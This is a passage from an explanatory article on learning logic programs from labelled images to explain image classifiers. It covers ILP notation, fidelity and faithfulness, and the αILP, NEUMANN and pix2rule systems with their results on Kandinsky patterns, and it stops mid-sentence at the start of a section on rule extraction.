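# Learning Logic Programs from Images to Explain Classifiers: What the Rules Reveal and Where They Fail

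## What does a logic program learned from images say?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers general rules from examples and writes them in logic. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. For much of its history the examples were already symbolic, such as chemical structures or lists of letters, but researchers now also apply ILP to images. The system receives images labelled positive or negative and returns a rule such as "the image is positive if it contains a red triangle".

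Learned logic programs are appealing because people can read them. An image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to classes, is now nearly always a neural network, and its decisions come from a great many numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A person can read a rule about triangles, disagree with it, and draw a picture that would prove it wrong. Whether the rule accurately describes what a classifier does is a separate question, and stating it precisely takes a little notation.

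### Facts and clauses

Take a picture, img1, that contains a red triangle, a blue circle and a yellow square. In logical notation it becomes nine facts:

```
in(obj1,img1).   shape(obj1,triangle).   colour(obj1,red).
in(obj2,img1).   shape(obj2,circle).     colour(obj2,blue).
in(obj3,img1).   shape(obj3,square).     colour(obj3,yellow).
```

Each fact is a predicate (the name of a property or relation) applied to particular things. For example, `shape(obj1,triangle)` means that object 1 is a triangle. A predicate can also relate two objects, as in `closeby(obj1,obj2)`. People can write facts by hand, but systems that learn from images use a neural network, called the perception module, to produce them from the pixels. The module often attaches a probability to each fact, such as 0.97 for `colour(obj1,red)`. The examples below treat facts as certain.

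A clause, or rule, looks like this:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle), colour(O1,red).
```

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The symbol `:-` means "if", and each comma means "and". Capitalized words are variables, and lower-case words name particular things. In English, the rule is that an image X is positive if it contains an object that is a triangle and is red.

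The notation has no sign for "there is an object", but that meaning follows from how clauses treat variables. As Cropper and Dumančić (2020) explain in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, a clause by convention holds for every value of its variables. This clause therefore covers every pairing of an image X with an object O1, so one object that satisfies the body is enough to make X positive. In symbols, ∀X ∀O1 (body → pos(X)) is equivalent to ∀X ((∃O1 body) → pos(X)), because O1 does not occur in the head. For img1, obj1 satisfies all three conditions, so img1 is positive even though obj2 and obj3 fail.

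It matters a good deal which conditions share a variable. Compare:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle), in(O2,X), colour(O2,red).
```

This clause asks for a triangle and for something red. They can be two objects or one and the same, since nothing in the notation forces O1 and O2 apart. (An extra condition such as `not_equal(O1,O2)` would.)

A logic program is a set of clauses, and it expresses "or" through clauses with the same head, without a separate symbol. The head is true if the body of at least one of those clauses is true. For example, if a program contains both the red-triangle clause and `pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,circle), colour(O1,blue).`, an image is positive if it contains a red triangle or a blue circle.

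Many systems also allow "not", where `not p` is true when the program cannot prove p. This relies on the closed-world assumption, which counts anything that does not follow from the program as false. So if the perception module misses a small circle in the corner of a picture, a rule's condition "no circle" will still hold for that picture.

This notation expresses things that a heat map, the usual explanation for an image classifier, leaves out. A heat map colours the pixels that weighed most in a decision. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* that highlighting a green block and a blue block does not show whether the classifier needs both blocks or needs the green one on top of the blue one. Similarly, in an example from Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, the map highlights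 a large grey cube but does not show whether its colour mattered. A clause would show this by including or omitting `colour(O1,grey)`.

### The learning task

An ILP problem has three ingredients. Background knowledge B holds the facts about the images, plus any general definitions the designers want to supply. The positive examples E⁺ are statements the rules should reproduce, and the negative examples E⁻ are statements they should not. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that

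- for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e (H is *complete*);
- for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e (H is *consistent*).

The sign ⊨ stands for entailment, which means the statement on the right is true whenever everything on the left is true. We can check entailment by hand with just four images.

| Image | Label | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| img1 | positive | red triangle, blue circle, yellow square |
| img2 | positive | red triangle, blue square |
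| img3 | negative | blue triangle, red circle |
| img4 | negative | red square, yellow circle |

Here E⁺ contains pos(img1) and pos(img2), and E⁻ contains pos(img3) and pos(img4). Start with a short clause:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle).
```

It entails both positives, but it also entails pos(img3), because img3 has a blue triangle. The clause is too general. Adding conditions to a body can only shrink the set of images that satisfy it, so try a longer one:

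```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle), colour(O1,red),
          in(O2,X), shape(O2,circle).
```

This clause excludes both negatives, but it is too specific because it also excludes img2, which has no circle. The red-triangle clause fits because img1 and img2 each contain a red triangle, the triangle in img3 is blue, and img4 has no triangle. The clause with separate variables for the triangle and the red thing fails because it also covers img3, which contains a triangle and something red.

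Unfortunately the red-triangle clause is not the only one that fits. So does this:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle), in(O2,X), shape(O2,square).
```

Both positives contain a triangle and a square, and neither negative does, so the four images don't distinguish between the two clauses. A fifth image with a red triangle, a blue circle and no square would, because it is positive under the red-triangle clause and negative under the other. Without such an image, the learner needs another basis for choosing, and a common one is length. The red-triangle clause has three conditions and the other has four, so a learner that prefers short rules returns the red-triangle clause. That preference comes from the people who built the learner, and the images don't support it.

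The designers also decide which rival rules can be learned by setting the language bias, which restricts predicates and clause shapes in advance. Cropper and Dumančić give a small example with people instead of pictures. Alice is happy, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and only Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Of the six clauses they allow, one is both complete and consistent, and it says that a person is happy if they are a lego builder and enjoy lego. None of the six contains "not", but if negation were allowed, "enjoys lego and is not an estate agent" would fit the same four people just as well.

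The restrictions are often tight for images. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) starts its search on one set of rendered scenes from the clause `ch(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X)`, so every candidate rule includes two objects. For another task, its vocabulary has ready-made predicates such as `same_shape_pair`. If no predicate refers to shadows or background texture, the learned rules will not contain them, even when they determine the class.

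Real data also contain errors, so there may be no clause that is both complete and consistent. Most systems look for the best compromise between the two. Cropper and Dumančić cite Aleph, a widely used ILP program, whose default score is the number of positive examples a hypothesis entails minus the number of negative examples it entails.

### Kandinsky patterns and Bongard problems

This research often uses two kinds of visual puzzle. One is the Kandinsky pattern, a set of simple computer-generated pictures, typically of coloured circles, squares and triangles, that all satisfy one statement. Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, call that statement the ground truth. Because it is recorded, anyone can check a learned rule against it.

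Their worked example has four objects per picture, and the ground truth is that these form two separate pairs of equal shape, where one pair also shares a colour and the other does not. "Two pairs of equal shape" is too general because it includes pictures where both pairs match in colour. "Two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too specific because it excludes pictures that follow the same pattern with squares. If K_h is the set of pictures that satisfy a hypothesis and K_gt the set that satisfies the ground truth, the pictures that refute the hypothesis are those in exactly one of the sets, (K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h). Researchers with a generator can search for such pictures, and a rule is right when there are none.

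A Bongard problem, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, consists of twelve drawings, six on each side, and the solver has to state a rule that separates the sides. There is no extra drawing to test the rule on and no generator to produce one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) note in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that a problem may have several correct rules. The solver may also have to come up with new concepts, as in one problem where the sides differ in whether a shape has a horizontal or a vertical "neck". A learner with a fixed list of predicates can do very well on Kandinsky patterns but still be unable to express that rule.

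### Three ways a rule can belong to a classifier

When a paper presents the red-triangle clause as the explanation of a classifier, the conclusions a reader can draw depend on how the clause was obtained.

A learned clause may be a *built-in rule*. In that case, the perception module detects the objects and the clause computes the answer, so changing the clause changes the decisions. αILP, which learns its clauses from images, works this way.

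A logic program learned from images may be an *extracted rule*, a clause assembled from the internal units of an ordinary network after training. These units are the intermediate numbers the network computes between pixels and answer. The finding is something like "when these two units are active, the network tends to answer positive". A person or another program gave the units the names "triangle" and "red".

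The program may instead be a *fitted rule*, which can be learned without examining the network's internals. Rabold and colleagues took one image, swapped patches of it around, ran the network on each altered copy, and used its classifications to give Aleph positive and negative examples. In one case, three positive and four negative examples were enough for Aleph to return a clause describing a green square to the left of a blue one. This is the ILP task described above, except that E⁺ and E⁻ are based on the network's classifications instead of the true labels. The clause therefore describes how the network classifies images similar to the original, but contains no information about the network's internals.

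*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, draws the main boundary in the same place. It sorts 273 studies by when symbols are introduced. In 123 of them, symbolic reasoning is part of the running model, as it is with built-in rules. Another 79 use methods applied after training, which leave the network unchanged and return a symbolic stand-in with a readable meaning, whose predictions approximate the network's on some range of inputs. Extracted and fitted rules both fit that description. The remaining 71 use symbolic knowledge during training, so the rules are an input to the model rather than a finding about it. The review also warns that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation understandable. For example, a clause with forty conditions and badly chosen names would be hard to follow.

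A rule that a model only states in text has none of these connections. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text, might name spirals as the difference between two sets of drawings but in practice rely on something else. They had the model turn candidate rules into small Python programs, tuned the numerical thresholds, and used the programs to label new drawings if at least one program got 90% of the training drawings right. Otherwise the model labelled the drawings directly, which again left the labels unconnected to the rules.

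Requiring programs lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Given the correct rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, labelled 83.5% of held-out drawings correctly by its own reasoning, 82.1% through programs, and 86.5% with a mixture of the two. Programs did better on spatial problems (79.2% against 74.4%) but worse on conceptual ones (85.8% against 90.4%), so some rules that are easy to put into words seem hard to turn into working programs.

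### Agreement and faithfulness

The simplest check on an extracted or fitted rule is to count agreements. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rules and the original model give the same answer. For test images x₁, …, xₙ, a network f and a rule set r,

fidelity = (number of images xᵢ with r(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n.

Fidelity does not depend on the true labels. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a rule matches the network on all 100, the rule has 100% fidelity and repeats the network's ten mistakes, as a description of the network should.

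Calling a rule *faithful* makes the stronger claim that it names what actually produces the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their distinctions also apply to images. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that human judgement should not enter into a test of faithfulness. This matters for rules about shapes, because "contains a red triangle" would sound like a sensible reason even if the network were doing something else. They also suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any simplified account of a network will be wrong on some input.

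Low fidelity is evidence against a rule, but a rule with high fidelity may still misdescribe how the network reasons. Inferring faithfulness from agreement assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the testing in their field relies on this assumption. It is unreliable on limited data, since a network that responds to a triangle together with a square agrees with the red-triangle clause on all four images above. More test images, including unusual ones, would expose that difference. But even agreement on every possible image would not show that the network and the rule work in the same way, because a lookup table and a short rule can give identical answers by different processes.

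A built-in rule automatically agrees with the model's decisions, provided the printed clause is everything that runs and not just the highest-weighted of several clauses. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is interpretable by design. A rule in plain words depends on three links, and the one from *rule to decision* is only the most obvious.

Another link runs from *word to image*. A predicate's grounding is the connection between its name and what the network detects. Suppose the perception module's detector for `triangle` in fact responds to any shape with a pointed top. The clause still computes every decision exactly as printed, and fidelity is perfect, yet the English sentence "positive if it contains a red triangle" is false. Extracted rules seem especially prone to this problem, because someone names the units after training, and training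 may not have pushed a unit towards the meaning of its later name.

The link from *rule to data* can break even when the other two hold. In an example from Stammer and colleagues, the true class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is grey in every training scene of that class. Grey is then a confounder, a feature that goes with the class in the training data without being part of its definition. A clause with `colour(O1,grey)` and a clause without it fit those scenes equally well. If a network depends on the grey, the clause that includes it describes the network faithfully but defines the class incorrectly. A learner biased toward short clauses, fitted to that network's answers on the same scenes, would leave the grey out. Its rule would define the class correctly and agree with the network on every scene, but it would not show that the network depends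 on grey, which is what the network's users most need to know.

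## How is a clause learned from labelled pictures?

A person can find the red-triangle clause by hand because the example has only four images and someone has written down the facts. A system that starts from pixels has to produce the facts, each with some uncertainty, and then choose among hundreds or thousands of clauses. *αILP* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does both. Its clauses are built-in rules, so they compute the classifier's answer.

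αILP works in stages. A neural network finds the objects in a picture, and a converter turns the network's output into facts with probabilities. A search then proposes candidate clauses, and training gives each candidate a weight. Finally, the researchers print the clause with the largest weight as the learned rule.

### From pixels to probable facts

The perception module can be any network that takes a picture and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each object in it. For Kandinsky patterns, Shindo and colleagues used YOLO, a common object detector that draws a box around each object and classifies it. They gave it nine classes, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, such as "red triangle". For rendered three-dimensional scenes, they used slot attention, a network that divides a scene among a fixed number of slots and describes one object per slot. Its vectors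 cover shape, size, colour, material and position.

Both networks learn their categories from annotated pictures before any rule learning starts. For the Kandinsky experiments, the researchers generated 15,000 training figures with two to ten random objects each, and recorded the class and bounding box of every object. These figures followed no pattern, so they gave the detector no information about the rules to be learned later.

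ml-research's *Valuation Functions*, part of the documentation that the researchers publish with their code, lists what the vector contains: four box coordinates, then values for red, yellow, blue, square, circle and triangle, and finally the confidence that there is an object at all. The example vector there has 0.98 in the first colour place and in the first shape place, and 0.01 for every other colour and shape. By that order, the object is a red square. The documentation labels it a red circle, which is presumably a slip, but it is a reminder that the word "circle" is tied to the picture only by a position in a list.

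A *neural predicate* links the vector to the logic. It has a valuation function, which computes the probability of a fact from the vectors of the objects involved. For `colour(obj1,red)`, the function multiplies the three colour values by 1, 0 and 0 and adds the results, which gives 0.98. This just looks up the value for red, so nothing in the function has to be learned.

Relations take more work. The function for `closeby(obj1,obj2)` finds the centres c₁ and c₂ of the two boxes and computes

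v(obj1, obj2) = σ(w · ‖c₁ − c₂‖ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w is negative, the probability falls as the distance grows, and training sets how near two objects must be to count as close. A similar predicate, `online`, describes five objects that lie in a line. Its function fits a straight line to their centres and converts the remaining error into a probability. Shindo and colleagues trained each of these two predicates on 10,000 figures made for the purpose, again before learning any rules.

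The converter then assigns a probability to every fact the vocabulary allows. Facts that the designers supply as background knowledge get 1, and facts that are not background knowledge and have no valuation function start at 0.

According to ml-research's *src package*, the reference pages for the code, the colour and shape probabilities from YOLO are both copies of the detector's confidence in the combined class. If the detector's confidence in a red triangle is 0.9, the converter records 0.9 for red and 0.9 for triangle, with no separate estimate of either.

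### Scoring a clause on one picture

In ordinary logic, a clause is either satisfied or not. αILP needs a version of logic that works with probabilities and changes smoothly, because it learns by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce the error.

Suppose we apply the red-triangle clause to a picture with two objects. The perception module assigns separate probabilities to colour and shape, and assigns probability 1 to both objects being in the picture.

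| Choice for O1 | red | triangle | product |
|---|---|---|---|
| obj1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| obj2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The "and" between conditions becomes multiplication, so the body scores 0.72 if O1 is obj1 and 0.18 if O1 is obj2. The clause needs only one suitable object, so αILP has to combine these two numbers with an "or". It uses a function called soft-or:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/S) · γ · log(e^(x₁/γ) + … + e^(xₙ/γ)).

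Here γ is a small positive number that controls the smoothing, and log is the natural logarithm. S is normally 1. If a result would exceed 1, S takes the value of the largest result and brings it back to 1. With γ = 0.01, the default in the code, the example gives

0.01 · log(e^72 + e^18) = 0.72 + 0.01 · log(1 + e^(−54)) ≈ 0.72.

The second object has practically no effect, so soft-or is close to the largest value. Shindo and colleagues avoid the exact maximum because using it repeatedly can interrupt the flow of gradients, which show the direction in which to adjust each number. But at γ = 0.01 the smoothing only matters for near ties. In this example, obj2's share of the gradient is about e^(−54), which is effectively zero.

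A common alternative is the probabilistic sum, x + y − xy. It gives 0.72 + 0.18 − 0.1296 ≈ 0.77, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. The two methods differ much more when a picture contains many doubtful objects. For ten objects that each score 0.18, none of which looks much like a red triangle, the probabilistic sum is 0.86 and the soft-or is only 0.20. However, a soft-or score is not the probability that the picture contains a red triangle, even if every input probability is correct.

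Multiplication can count the same uncertainty twice when the detector is YOLO. If YOLO is 0.9 confident in "red triangle" and the converter copies that number into both the colour fact and the shape fact, the product is 0.81. This does no harm when the detector is almost always nearly certain, as it can be with clean, computer-drawn shapes.

Some conditions need an extra step. No network computes `same_shape_pair(O1,O2)`, for example. The designers define it with a background clause:

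```
same_shape_pair(X,Y) :- shape(X,Z), shape(Y,Z).
```

αILP must derive this fact before it can use it in another clause. It therefore applies all its clauses several times over, and each round can use what the previous round derived. This procedure is called forward chaining. After the last round, the value of `pos(img)` is the classifier's output. Since every operation along the way has a derivative, the researchers can compute how the output would change if they gave any clause a little more weight.

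### Searching for candidates

Gradient descent can adjust the weight of a clause but can't write a new one, so αILP first needs a list of candidates. It builds the list with a beam search. For a rule about two objects, the search starts from a clause that nearly every picture satisfies:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X).
```

The program extends this clause with each condition the designers allow, such as `colour(O1,red)` or `closeby(O1,O2)`. It scores the resulting clauses, keeps at most the best 20, and extends those in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, it passes on all the clauses it kept in any round, including the short ones.

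The score for a clause R is the sum of its outputs over the positive examples:

eval(R) = Σ p(positive | e, R), for all e in E⁺.

This stage does not use the negative examples. Shindo and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because the search narrows a clause with each condition it adds, so the clauses stop matching the negative examples as they grow.

With this scoring, no clause can score higher than the one the search started from. That clause, "The picture contains two objects", is true of every positive example, and each further condition leaves the score the same or lowers it. The search therefore prefers conditions that the positive pictures have in common, whether or not the negatives share them. If every picture in both classes contained a circle, adding `shape(O1,circle)` would not lower the score, and the condition would stay in the beam even though it doesn't help distinguish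 the classes.

It also makes classes with an "or" in their definition harder to learn. Suppose half of the positive pictures contain a red triangle and the other half a blue circle. Each of the two correct clauses covers only half of the positives, so a clause with any condition that all the positives share will rank higher. If there are enough such conditions, the search could drop the correct clauses from the beam before it uses any negative examples. The αILP experiments don't test this, because a single clause defines each of their classes.

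### Choosing between the candidates

In the last stage, αILP uses both kinds of example. It gives every candidate clause a weight and uses the softmax function to convert the weights into shares that add up to 1. The output for a picture is the average of the clauses' scores, weighted by these shares. For a class that needs several clauses, αILP keeps several sets of weights, uses each set to select one clause, and combines the results with soft-or.

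Consider img3 from the earlier example, a negative picture with a blue triangle and a red circle. Suppose there are two candidates. The red-triangle clause scores 0.05 on this picture and the clause "contains a triangle" scores 0.95. With equal shares, the output is p = 0.5. αILP measures its error with the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a positive picture and 0 for a negative one. Here the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the red-triangle clause had a share of 0.9, the output would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 and the loss would fall to about 0.15. Gradient descent therefore shifts weight towards the red-triangle clause. Positive pictures do little to reverse this, because both clauses score well on them.

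This training changes only the clause weights. The detector and the functions behind `closeby` and `online` stay fixed, so the class labels don't affect what the network treats as red or close.

In the published experiments, one clause ended up with a weight of nearly 1 and the others with almost 0, so printing the top clause left out very little. That does not happen automatically. ml-research's *Building a Learner*, a tutorial with a short run of 20 passes through the data, ends with this clause on top, at a weight of only 0.34:

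```
pos(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), colour(O2,red), diff_colour_pair(O1,O2),
          in(O1,X), in(O2,X), shape(O2,triangle).
```

The pattern in the tutorial also requires the two objects to have different shapes, and this clause has no such condition.

### What people supply beforehand

Besides the annotated objects and the examples of closeness, the designers provide text files, shown in the tutorial, that list every predicate and every value it can take, such as `red`, `yellow` and `blue`. They also write the background clauses for ready-made relations like `same_shape_pair`. They have to state that red and blue are different colours, since nothing in the logic implies it. The Kandinsky experiments needed twelve facts of this kind for three colours and three shapes.

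Mode declarations then limit how the search may use the vocabulary. For example, `colour(+object,#colour)` means that the first argument must be a variable already in the clause and the second must be a fixed colour. A minus sign would mean a new variable. The search can therefore try `colour(O1,red)`, but not `colour(O1,C), colour(O2,C)`, which would mean that two objects share a colour. It can find a rule about matching colours only because the designers added `same_colour_pair` to the vocabulary. They had to foresee that matching might matter, but they didn't have to know which objects would match.

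The designers also set how many objects a rule can mention and how many rounds the search runs. Shindo and colleagues recommend starting with small values and raising them until accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures is good enough. They regard the limit on rounds as protection against overfitting, in which rules become so specific that they fit the training pictures but fail on new ones. This matters for their results on scenes with a confounder.

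These requirements make the method hard to apply to new kinds of pictures. Wust (2026), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs*, notes that rule learners of this type work well on complex synthetic scenes but are often limited in open-world settings because they depend on predefined predicates and specialised detectors. Some newer work tries to relax these requirements. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), for example, describes a system that learns without symbolic labels for the objects and uses placeholder predicates instead.

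### Results on Kandinsky patterns

Shindo and colleagues tested αILP on four Kandinsky patterns:

- *Two pairs*: this is the pattern from Müller and Holzinger's worked example, in which only one of the two pairs matches in colour.
- *Closeby*: two objects are close together.
- *Red-triangle*: a red triangle is close to an object that differs from it in both colour and shape. This is a stricter rule than the red-triangle clause used above.
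- *Online-pair*: five objects lie on a line, and at least two of them share both shape and colour.

Each pattern had 20,000 training pictures, half positive and half negative, and 10,000 test pictures. A second version used 2,000 training pictures. For comparison, the researchers trained ResNet, a standard image classifier, directly on the pixels. They also trained a model that used the same pre-trained YOLO detector but replaced the clauses with an ordinary neural network. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, in per cent, with the larger training set first.

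| Pattern | ResNet | YOLO + neural network | αILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 50.0 / 50.1 | 99.0 / 91.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Closeby | 52.3 / 51.8 | 72.9 / 62.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Red-triangle | 55.0 / 50.7 | 83.0 / 78.3 | 100 / 100 |
| Online-pair | 50.6 / 50.9 | 80.2 / 75.7 | 100 / 100 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so ResNet learned almost nothing that carried over to new pictures. αILP made no mistakes, even with a tenth of the training data.

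The 2,000 pictures are a small part of what αILP learned from, although Shindo and colleagues conclude that it is data-efficient. The system used these pictures only to learn the clause weights. It had already used 15,000 annotated figures for the detector, 10,000 for each of the two learned relations, and 500 other positive pictures, from the validation set, for the clause search.

The comparison with the second network is also uneven, because that network had the same detector but not the trained relations. The closeby pattern depends entirely on one of those relations. αILP had already learned what "close" means from 10,000 figures and only had to select the predicate with that name. The two pairs pattern is a fairer test because its rule uses neither `closeby` nor `online`. On it, αILP led by one percentage point with 20,000 pictures and about eight with 2,000, though it also had ready-made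 predicates for matching shapes and colours.

For each pattern, αILP produced a single readable clause. Its successor NEUMANN, the system presented in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, used the same perception module and also reached 100% on all four. These are the clauses NEUMANN found, in the order of the table, with the conditions of the last one rearranged:

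```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), in(O3,X), in(O4,X),
          same_shape_pair(O1,O2), same_colour_pair(O1,O2),
          same_shape_pair(O3,O4), diff_colour_pair(O3,O4).

pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), closeby(O1,O2).

pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X), closeby(O1,O2),
          colour(O1,red), shape(O1,triangle),
          diff_shape_pair(O1,O2), diff_colour_pair(O1,O2).

pos(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X),
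          same_shape_pair(O1,O2), same_colour_pair(O1,O2),
          online(O1,O2,O3,O4,O5),
          in(O3,X), in(O4,X), in(O5,X).
```

The clauses match the definitions of the patterns if different variables stand for different objects, which the notation alone does not require. In the second clause, O1 and O2 could both be the same circle, which is at distance zero from itself. The clause would then classify every picture as positive, and accuracy would be 50%. The program scored 100%, so it must somehow prevent two variables from standing for the same object, but a reader could not tell that from the clause.

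The amount of computation needed for the search varied a good deal. The table shows the settings and computation used for αILP, and the number of conditions in the clauses above, excluding `in` conditions.

| Pattern | Objects allowed | Search rounds | Conditions in the clause | Clauses generated | Clauses kept | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2,686 | 26 | 627 |
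| Closeby | 2 | 2 | 1 | 274 | 5 | 58 |
| Red-triangle | 2 | 6 | 5 | 459 | 84 | 1,007 |
| Online-pair | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3,475 | 13 | 779 |

The slowest search, for red-triangle, generated only 459 clauses but took about two seconds for each, roughly ten times as long per clause as the other searches, so the number of clauses doesn't explain the search time. When learning the weights, αILP took between 52 and 1,081 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with about 29 for either neural network. At the slowest rate, the experiment's 100 passes would take about 30 hours. αILP needed fewer updates than the neural networks to reach high accuracy, so much of that time may have been unnecessary.

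In the table, the number of objects allowed equals the number in the true clause, and the number of search rounds is always one more than the number of conditions. The number of rounds follows the same pattern for the three classes of rendered scenes that Shindo and colleagues tested. Their procedure of starting small and checking accuracy could well lead to these values without anyone looking at the true rule. But it needs a large set of labelled pictures for checking and a clear signal that the rule is right, which in these experiments was perfect accuracy. αILP assumes that the search can reach a rule that classifies every example correctly. With real photographs there may be no such rule, and no obvious point at which to stop.

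### From ∂ILP to NEUMANN

αILP grew out of an earlier system, ∂ILP, which Evans and Grefenstette published in 2018. Traditional ILP programs could learn from very few examples, but a single wrong label could mislead them, and they could not work with raw pixels. Evans and Grefenstette turned the choice of a logic program into a problem for gradient descent. Their system generates all the clauses that fit a template, gives each one a weight, and trains the weights. A wrong label then adds to the error without ruling out an otherwise good program, and a neural network can supply the facts.

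Generating every clause is practical only if there are few of them. ∂ILP therefore allows at most two conditions in a body and two arguments in a predicate, according to *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. The red-triangle clause has three conditions, so it is too long, although a program could split it in two with an intermediate predicate for "is a red triangle". The predicate `online` takes five arguments, so ∂ILP cannot use it. In 2021 Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto replaced the templates with a beam search in ∂ILP-ST, and αILP applied that approach to pictures.

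αILP still inherited a problem with memory. Before it can reason, it has to replace the variables in each clause with particular objects in every possible way. If five variables stand for five different objects, there are 120 ways to do this, and with seven variables and seven objects there are 5,040. The program keeps a large table with an entry for every combination of a possible fact and a filled-in clause. With G facts and C filled-in clauses, memory use grows in proportion to G × C.

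*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, whose journal version appeared in 2024, presents NEUMANN, which stores the same information as a graph. Each fact and each filled-in clause is a node, and links connect a clause only to the facts it involves. Most entries in αILP's table pair unrelated facts and clauses. The graph leaves these out, so memory use grows in proportion to G + C. To reason, the program passes values along the links, first from the facts to the clauses that use them and then from the clauses to the facts they imply.

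NEUMANN's graph is about three-quarters the size of αILP's table for closeby (1,173 entries against 1,548), and about 3% of the size for red-triangle and online-pair. On another pattern, seven objects in a line, αILP ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, while NEUMANN classified every test picture correctly. The researchers supplied the clause for that pattern, so this was a test of reasoning with a long rule, not of learning one.

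NEUMANN also changes the search. αILP has to run each candidate clause separately over the examples. NEUMANN puts all the candidates into one program with equal weights, computes the loss, and asks how it would change if each weight increased slightly:

score of clause i = −∂loss/∂wᵢ, added up over the examples.

A clause gets a high score if giving it more weight would reduce the error. One forward and one backward pass through the program produce all the scores, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of candidates. The loss includes negative examples, so a clause that covers both classes equally no longer scores as well as one that separates them. NEUMANN adds random noise to the scores before it picks the clauses to extend, so lower-ranked clauses can be picked too.

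These changes let the researchers attempt much larger problems. In one task, each example used several rendered scenes to show the input and output of an operation, such as deleting an object from a row. NEUMANN learned programs for finding an item in a list, deleting an item, and sorting a list, all of which were correct on every test example. The program for finding an item refers to itself, which none of the Kandinsky clauses do. In a second task, the researchers gave the system clauses for answering questions like "what colour is the second object from the left after deleting the grey one?" This involved about 149,000 possible facts and 1.1 million filled-in clauses, compared with averages of 131 and 288 for the Kandinsky patterns. αILP again ran out of memory, while NEUMANN answered at least 98% of the questions correctly for each type of operation. People still had to supply the vocabulary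 and the mode declarations.

### Reading rules off layer weights

There is a way to learn rules by gradient descent without listing candidate clauses first. In pix2rule, a system from 2021, Cingillioglu and Russo built a neural network layer whose weights can be read as a rule after training. The layer takes facts as inputs, with 1 for true and −1 for false, and computes

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β),

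where tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. In an ordinary layer, training would set β freely. Here, the other weights determine it. For a unit that represents "and",

β = max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|,

and for a unit that represents "or", β is the same number with the opposite sign.

Suppose the inputs are "red", "triangle" and "large", and an "and" unit has weights 6, 6 and 0. Then β = 6 − 12 = −6. If the object is a red triangle, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If it is a blue triangle, the sum is −6 + 6 − 6 = −6, and the output is almost −1. Size has no effect because its weight is 0. The unit computes "red and triangle". If the weight for "red" were −6, it would compute "triangle and not red", so negation doesn't require a separate unit.

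A neural DNF module is a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives that each consist of conditions joined by "and". A logic program whose clauses share a head has the same structure. Each "and" unit corresponds to the body of a clause, and the "or" unit corresponds to the head.

This avoids αILP's beam search, which favours whatever the positive pictures share. The layer considers all the available conditions at once, and the negative examples influence the weights from the start. But training rarely produces weights as tidy as 6, 6 and 0. If the weights are 5.1, 4.2 and 0.3, someone has to decide that 0.3 means "irrelevant". Cingillioglu and Russo remove the weights that matter least and round the rest to fixed values. A neural DNF module becomes a logic program only after these steps, whereas every candidate in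 αILP is a proper clause throughout training. Removing and rounding weights can also change some of the module's answers, so the rule may not be as accurate as the trained network.

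## How are rules extracted from inside a trained image classifier?

αILP, NEUMANN and pix2rule produce rules because their designers built them to. Most image classifiers are ordinary neural networks with no clauses anywhere in them. To get rules out of such a network, researchers need something inside it that can serve as a predicate, and they usually choose the units just before the layers that compute the answer.

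In a convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard design for image classification, these units are filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across its input, producing a high value wherever the local pattern matches the weights. The resulting grid of values is the filter's feature map. VGG16, the CNN in the experiments below, has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and a few more layers turn their feature maps into a score for each class.

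The usual recipe has four steps:

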